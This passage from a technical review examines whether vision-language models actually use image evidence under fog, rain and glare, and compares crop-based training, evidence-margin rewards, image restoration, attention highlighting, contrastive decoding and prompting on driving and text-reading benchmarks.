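The weakness of this approach is that all six answers can miss the same objects. In images with seven or more relevant objects, the final model found only 38% of them, and most of those it missed were small and distant. Several answers can also agree on a wrong box. At the minimum support of two answers, only 54% of the boxes were correct. Both problems would probably be worse in fog, but Guan and colleagues leave adverse conditions to future work.

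### Pointing at evidence without using it

A model that has learned to select a region may still fail to use what the region contains. Zhao and colleagues tested this in DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV, three models that crop and enlarge parts of an image. CodeV's training rewards it for cropping the right region. They replaced each model's first crop with either one that contained the target or a random one that didn't, then read the text the model generated next.

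| Model | Reports an absent target | Overlooks a present target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes answered that the target was present almost regardless of what the crop showed, while CodeV usually answered that it was absent. The first three models cropped on more than 94% of questions, yet access to the crops raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it. CodeV's result is the most relevant to EGVOR because it shows that rewarding a model for choosing the right region does not ensure that the model uses that region.

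To find out how this happens, Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training. As training progressed, the model's accuracy without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on V*, and its rate of reporting absent targets rose from 52% to 100%. They argue that the model could answer more and more of the training questions from the whole image, so crops no longer affected the reward and nothing discouraged the model from ignoring them.

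FaithTwI is trained only on questions for which the correct image crop still helps. Each question is first tested on the current model with and without that crop, and is kept if the difference in accuracy is large enough. A second reward favours answering directly when no crop is needed. On HR-Bench 8K, a test of detail in very large images, the trained model scored 77.3% with crops and 71.5% without them, so the crops helped. Without the selection step, the model almost stopped cropping within 24 training steps.

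EGVOR doesn't receive crops, so the audit doesn't apply to it directly. But its rewards have the same gap, because they separately score the box's location, the description's match to the reference, and the answer. A model could earn all three rewards while basing its answer on the wet road.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) puts the missing check into the reward. For each answer, it replaces the image features in a region likely to contain the evidence with the average of the features nearby, and measures how much the log-probability of the answer falls. It then does the same to other regions of equal size. The margin $m$ compares the two:

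$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{evidence}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_{\text{other}} + \epsilon}\right).$$

Here $s_{\text{evidence}}$ is the fall for the evidence region, $\mu_{\text{other}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{other}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the falls for the other regions, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The reward multiplies the correctness score by a factor that rises steeply with $m$, then adds a bonus of $0.1\,m$. A correct answer earns about 0.98 if $m$ is 0.3, but only 0.02 if $m$ is −0.3. A wrong answer with $m$ = 0.9 earns more than that, 0.09, so the paper's claim that correctness always dominates isn't quite right.

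With this reward, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over nine tests rose from 61.2% to 67.1%, with gains on every test. The evidence regions came from existing object labels, which avoided the work of annotating each question. None of the tests was about bad weather, where the check has the same weakness as VAUQ. Masking a car that fog has nearly hidden changes little, so a correct answer based on that faint evidence would receive a low reward.

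The model trained this way answers without showing boxes, so a reader can't see what it relied on. EGVOR does show boxes, but its training doesn't include a check that the answer depends on them. The two approaches could be combined by masking the region the model cites and giving the full reward only if the correct answer then becomes less likely.

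## Improving the use of evidence without retraining

Training a model to locate evidence requires access to its weights and tens of thousands of suitable examples. Someone who has only the finished model can still change the image, use the model's attention to highlight parts of it, change the rule that picks each word, or rewrite the prompt. These methods require fewer resources than training, and they help when the image still contains the evidence but the model fails to use it.

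### Marking the evidence

The most direct method is to mark the photograph itself. Wei and colleagues put a red dot or box on the target and a green one on any object the question uses as a reference. Marking the black sedan in the rain helped InternVL3, but Qwen2.5-VL still mistook the car for a motorcycle. A mark shows a model where to look but does not make a blurred car easier to recognise.

Supplying the correct boxes as text had a similar, moderate effect on TreeBench. In both tests, people who already knew the answer chose the location. On the road, another system has to choose it. A separate object detector could mark something for the VLM to describe, but if it marks a parked car, it draws the VLM's attention away from a car that is turning. Marks are easier to use in city monitoring, where a reviewer can click on a doubtful spot and ask what is there.

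### Cropping and enlarging

Cropping helps in two ways. First, it spreads an object over more tokens. The pedestrian 50 metres away in the earlier example covers about half the area of one Qwen3.8 token. Enlarging that part of the image fourfold in width and height spreads the pedestrian over about eight tokens. This adds no information, but it can still change the answer, as it did when Qwen3.8 counted the stripes on a shoe.

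The second applies to systems that shrink the frame first. At Alpamayo R1's input size, the pedestrian is only 4 by 15 pixels. A crop from the original file restores the 12 by 42 pixels the camera recorded, so it adds real detail.

Neither effect removes fog, so a coat that is 20 levels darker than the road is still 20 levels darker after enlargement. Cropping can also remove useful surroundings, such as the junction that makes a turn likely. This may be why cropping clear images hurt the performance of most of the models in Vankadaru and DuTell's tests. Sending the whole frame with the crop keeps the surroundings but uses more tokens.

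Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using a model's own attention to choose the crop and then sharpening or dehazing only that region.

### Restoring the image before asking

A restoration model cleans up a degraded image before it goes to the VLM. *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six general question sets with 16 artificial corruptions. The main model was Bagel, an open model that can both generate images and answer questions about them. The table gives average scores under the heaviest corruption.

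| Answering model | Restoration model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bagel | None | 59.6 |
| Bagel | NAFNet | 61.4 |
| Bagel | Qwen-Image-2.0 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DiffBIR | 63.3 |

Bagel scored 66.9 on the clean images, so the best restoration recovered about a third of the points lost to corruption. That restoration raised the score on five of the six question sets but lowered it on MMStar, from 55.5 to 54.0.

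RealWorldQA, which includes many photographs taken from cars, is the set closest to street scenes. Restoration raised Bagel's score on it from 58.4 to 61.7. But Bagel had scored 58.2 on the clean versions, so the corruption had not lowered its score. The gain must come from something other than reversing the corruption, such as chance or extra sharpening by the image generator.

The corruptions include blur, darkness, noise and a dirty lens, but not rain, snow or fog. The results are therefore mild evidence that restoration helps with camera faults, and they don't show whether it helps in bad weather.

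In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran models on pairs of clean and degraded images, then copied the internal states of selected image tokens from the clean run into the degraded one. In four models with a vision encoder, copying between 12 and 23 well-chosen tokens had half the effect of copying all of them. Copying tokens in random order took four to fifteen times as many to reach the same effect. Restoring a small region of an image could therefore provide much of the benefit of restoring all of it, if a method can find the right region.

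Copying the clean image states no longer repaired the answer past a certain layer of the language model, and that layer differs between models. This favours methods that change the image itself over ones that adjust the image tokens late in processing.

The main danger of image restoration is that a generative model can add details the camera didn't record. It can turn a grey smear into a sharp car, and the VLM can't distinguish generated pixels from recorded ones. Asking the same question about the original and restored images would expose some of these cases, because a car that appears only after restoration may not be real.

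### Highlighting what the model attends to

Models sometimes attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. Liu and colleagues designed Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA) for this problem. It uses the model's attention to dim the rest of the image, then asks the question again:

1. **Choose the layers.** This happens once per model. On about 100 images with marked evidence, measure how well each layer's attention separates evidence from everything else, and keep the best 10% of layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these are layers 18, 22 and 24 of 28.
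2. **Score the patches.** Run the model on the new image and question for a single output token, and average the attention that each image patch receives in the chosen layers.
3. **Remove outliers.** If a patch scores more than ten times as high as every neighbour, replace its score with the neighbours' average.
4. **Smooth the scores.** Blur the map so that it has no hard edges.
5. **Dim the image.** Multiply each pixel by a factor that depends on its smoothed score $\tilde e$:

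$$\hat I = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde e\big)\, I.$$

6. **Ask again.** Give the model the dimmed image and tell it to concentrate on the highlighted part.

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. VEA then leaves the image unchanged where $\tilde e$ is 1 and halves its brightness where $\tilde e$ is 0. This makes competing regions less prominent without making the evidence any clearer. In the fog example, the coat and road have pixel values of 142 and 162. In a highlighted region they keep those values, so the coat is no easier to see. In a dimmed region the values become 71 and 81, and the difference shrinks from 20 to 10.

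The highlight is also broad. The smoothing window spans half the image's shorter side, or 450 pixels in a frame of 1,600 by 900, so a highlight on a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide will also cover much of the street.

VEA raised the accuracy of all eight models by 3.6 to 11.1 points on four tests of reading text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. With 30% of the image patches hidden at random, it raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on the photographs by 25.8 points.

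Some of these gains may not come from the highlighting. The final prompt tells the model to use only words that appear in the picture, which is useful on a text-reading test, and the ordinary prompt lacks this instruction. Liu and colleagues tested VEA without the outlier removal, the layer selection and the smoothing, but not without the instruction. In addition, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 ran out of memory when producing attention maps, so both used maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model that gained the most, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, was therefore using maps from a stronger model.

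### VEA on driving questions

Mammen and colleagues applied VEA to their five models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on clean images and averaged over the four corruptions (glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion).

| Model | DrivingVQA | NuScenes-QA-mini | STRIDE-QA Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | +7.4 / +7.4 | +8.0 / +5.9 | −4.1 / −2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.2 / +2.4 | −0.2 / +1.5 | +6.0 / +6.8 |
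| Gemma4-E4B | +0.8 / +1.7 | −0.8 / −0.3 | −1.1 / +0.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.5 / +0.3 | −4.0 / −2.4 | +3.3 / +2.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | +1.3 / −0.1 | +1.3 / +0.2 | −0.9 / +0.4 |

Where VEA helped, it usually helped about as much on clean images as on degraded ones, so it wasn't undoing the degradation. The clearest exception is Qwen3.5-9B on NuScenes-QA-mini. Glare lowered its score by 12.6 points and VEA recovered 5.4 of them, while its effect in the other conditions was close to zero. Dimming a large white glare spot may have made it less distracting.

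VEA lowered Alpamayo's accuracy on the clean STRIDE-QA Bench questions by 4.1 points from 9.5%, a loss of over two fifths of its correct answers. Mammen and colleagues explain that VEA adds no information about movement over time, which many of these questions require. That would explain why accuracy did not improve, but not why it fell, and Qwen3.5-9B gained 6 points on the same questions.

Alpamayo gained the most from the highlighting, which is also puzzling. The layers listed for its attention maps are 0, 2, 4 and 13 of 36, mostly very early ones. In the models that Liu and colleagues examined, early layers spread their attention over the image without picking out the evidence, so Alpamayo's highlights may have been among the least informative.

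Alpamayo's gain on DrivingVQA may come from a higher output limit. The run with VEA allowed 512 output tokens, against 128 for the baseline. A model that reasons at length could reach the lower limit before giving its answer, and Alpamayo had the lowest baseline of the five models. The listed settings show no such difference for NuScenes-QA-mini, so Alpamayo's 8-point gain there needs another explanation. Dimming each image with the attention map of an unrelated photograph, while keeping the prompt and output limit the same, would test whether the location of the highlight matters.

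The fourth set, Open Spatial Reasoning, has only 50 questions, so each answer is worth 2 points. On this set, Gemma4-E4B's 14-point loss under glare amounts to seven answers, and Qwen3.5-9B's 8-point gain on clean images amounts to four.

Confidence did not always become more reliable when accuracy improved. On DrivingVQA, Alpamayo's calibration got worse and its confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well. DriveFusionQA-4B's accuracy barely changed, but its confidence generally became more informative.

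VEA also adds a delay, usually less than a second per question but about 1.3 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on STRIDE-QA Bench. A car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in 3 seconds, which is further than the wet-road stopping distance calculated earlier. The delay hardly matters for a city reviewing photographs overnight.

### Subtracting the answer to a ruined image

Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes how the model picks each word. The model processes the real image and a copy buried in noise. Words that score well even with the noisy copy probably owe their score to the language prior, so the method subtracts part of that score. If $\ell(y \mid I)$ is the raw score, or logit, of word $y$ given image $I$, the new probability is

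$$P(y) \propto \exp\big((1+\gamma)\,\ell(y \mid I) - \gamma\,\ell(y \mid I_{\text{noise}})\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. A cut-off first removes words that were very unlikely with the real image, so that the subtraction can't promote nonsense.

With two possible answers, the same rule applies to their log-odds. Take the earlier U-turn example, in which the prior gives a turning car log-odds of −2, or 12%. If the image adds evidence $e$ and the noisy copy adds none, then

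$$(1+\gamma)(-2+e) - \gamma(-2) = -2 + (1+\gamma)\,e.$$

The method leaves the prior at full strength and multiplies the evidence from the image, doubling it when $\gamma$ = 1. The table gives the probability that the model outputs the correct answer, which is that the car is turning.

| What the rain leaves | Evidence | Real image | Noisy copy | After contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak sign of turning | +1.5 | 38% | 12% | 73% |
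| Almost nothing | +0.2 | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| A misleading shape | −0.5 | 8% | 12% | 5% |

In the first row, the method recovers the right answer. In the second, the real image is nearly as uninformative as the noisy copy, so the method has little to amplify. In the third, rain makes the car appear to be driving straight, and the method increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

Noise can also change what the scene seems to show. A noisy image of a street may resemble a snowstorm, which makes "slow down" more likely. Suppose the model gives "slow down" a probability of 73% with the real image and 92% with the noisy copy. With $\gamma$ = 1, the adjusted probability is 38%, and the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one.

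For the same reason, I expect contrastive decoding to make the model less likely to abstain. "I cannot tell" is the most sensible reply to a ruined image, so it should score highly with the noisy copy and lose the most in the subtraction. Mammen and colleagues mention contrastive decoding but tested only VEA, so the effect of contrastive decoding on their degraded driving images is unknown. The method also needs access to the model's scores and roughly doubles the computation for each word.

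### Changing the prompt

Prompting can be used with any model, including closed ones, but not all prompts help. Liu and colleagues tried two on the same eight models and four text-reading tests. Telling a model to focus on the most relevant visual evidence changed accuracy by 0.1 points on average. Asking it to describe the image first, then adding that description to the input before it answered, raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

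A description is useful when the evidence is a word on a sign, because the model can copy the word and then reason from text. It is less promising for the rainy U-turn. The description prompt contains the image but not the question, so the model may not mention a small car in the distance. If the description includes a tram that isn't there, that error becomes part of the input for the final answer. Including the question in the first prompt would help the model mention relevant details like the car, but would not help prevent it from describing objects that aren't there.

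Plain step-by-step prompting produced a slightly smaller gain on AD²-Bench, adding 2.5 points to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score while nearly tripling the length of its answers. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the tests differ, but both methods prompt the model to write more about the same image.

Hao and colleagues tested extra reasoning in text more stringently by training Bagel to reason about corrupted images in words alone. Its average score under heavy corruption stayed at 59.6, but its score rose by 4.7 points on one question set and fell by over 4 on two others, including RealWorldQA.

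Another idea is to ask the model about image quality before asking the question, so that it could abstain or pass the image to a restoration model. Hao and colleagues trained Bagel to make a similar judgment, and it generated a cleaner internal version of the image for 5% of lightly corrupted images and 36% of heavily corrupted ones. Its average under heavy corruption rose to 65.0, higher than any separate restoration model achieved. A model without this training may judge less well when simply asked.

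In Zhang and colleagues' test with hidden objects, prompting GPT-5-mini to check visibility before answering made it better at abstaining but worse at answering. Liu and colleagues likewise list among typical model errors refusals to answer when the evidence was present and the model was attending to it.

### Matching the method to the failure

The right method depends on where the evidence was lost.

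| Problem | Method most likely to help |
|---|---|
| The model looks in the wrong place | A mark from a person or a detector |
| Resizing has made the object too small | A crop from the original file |
| Blur or noise hides a shape that is still partly there | Restoration |
| The model attends to the evidence but follows its prior | VEA or contrastive decoding |
| The evidence is text that the model can read | A description before the answer |
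| The camera did not record the evidence | Another view or sensor, or abstention |

The last row has no remedy based on the same image, for a mathematical reason. Let $S$ be the street, $\tilde I$ the degraded photograph and $f$ any program that edits the photograph. With MI for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, the data-processing inequality gives

$$\text{MI}\big(S;\, f(\tilde I)\big) \le \text{MI}\big(S;\, \tilde I\big).$$

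Editing an image, for example by cropping or restoring it, can make its information easier for the VLM to use, but it can't add information about the particular street shown. A restoration model does add knowledge of what streets usually look like, but this is another prior, supplied through the image instead of through language.

If glare adds 100 to every pixel in part of an image, a pedestrian's coat with a value of 170 and the wall behind it with a value of 210 both reach the maximum of 255. In a photograph of the same scene without the pedestrian, that area also becomes 255 throughout. The two photographs are then identical, so any program must produce the same output for both. A restoration model would probably fill the white area with plain wall, since most stretches of wall have nobody in front of them, and the VLM would then report an empty pavement from a sharp, convincing picture.
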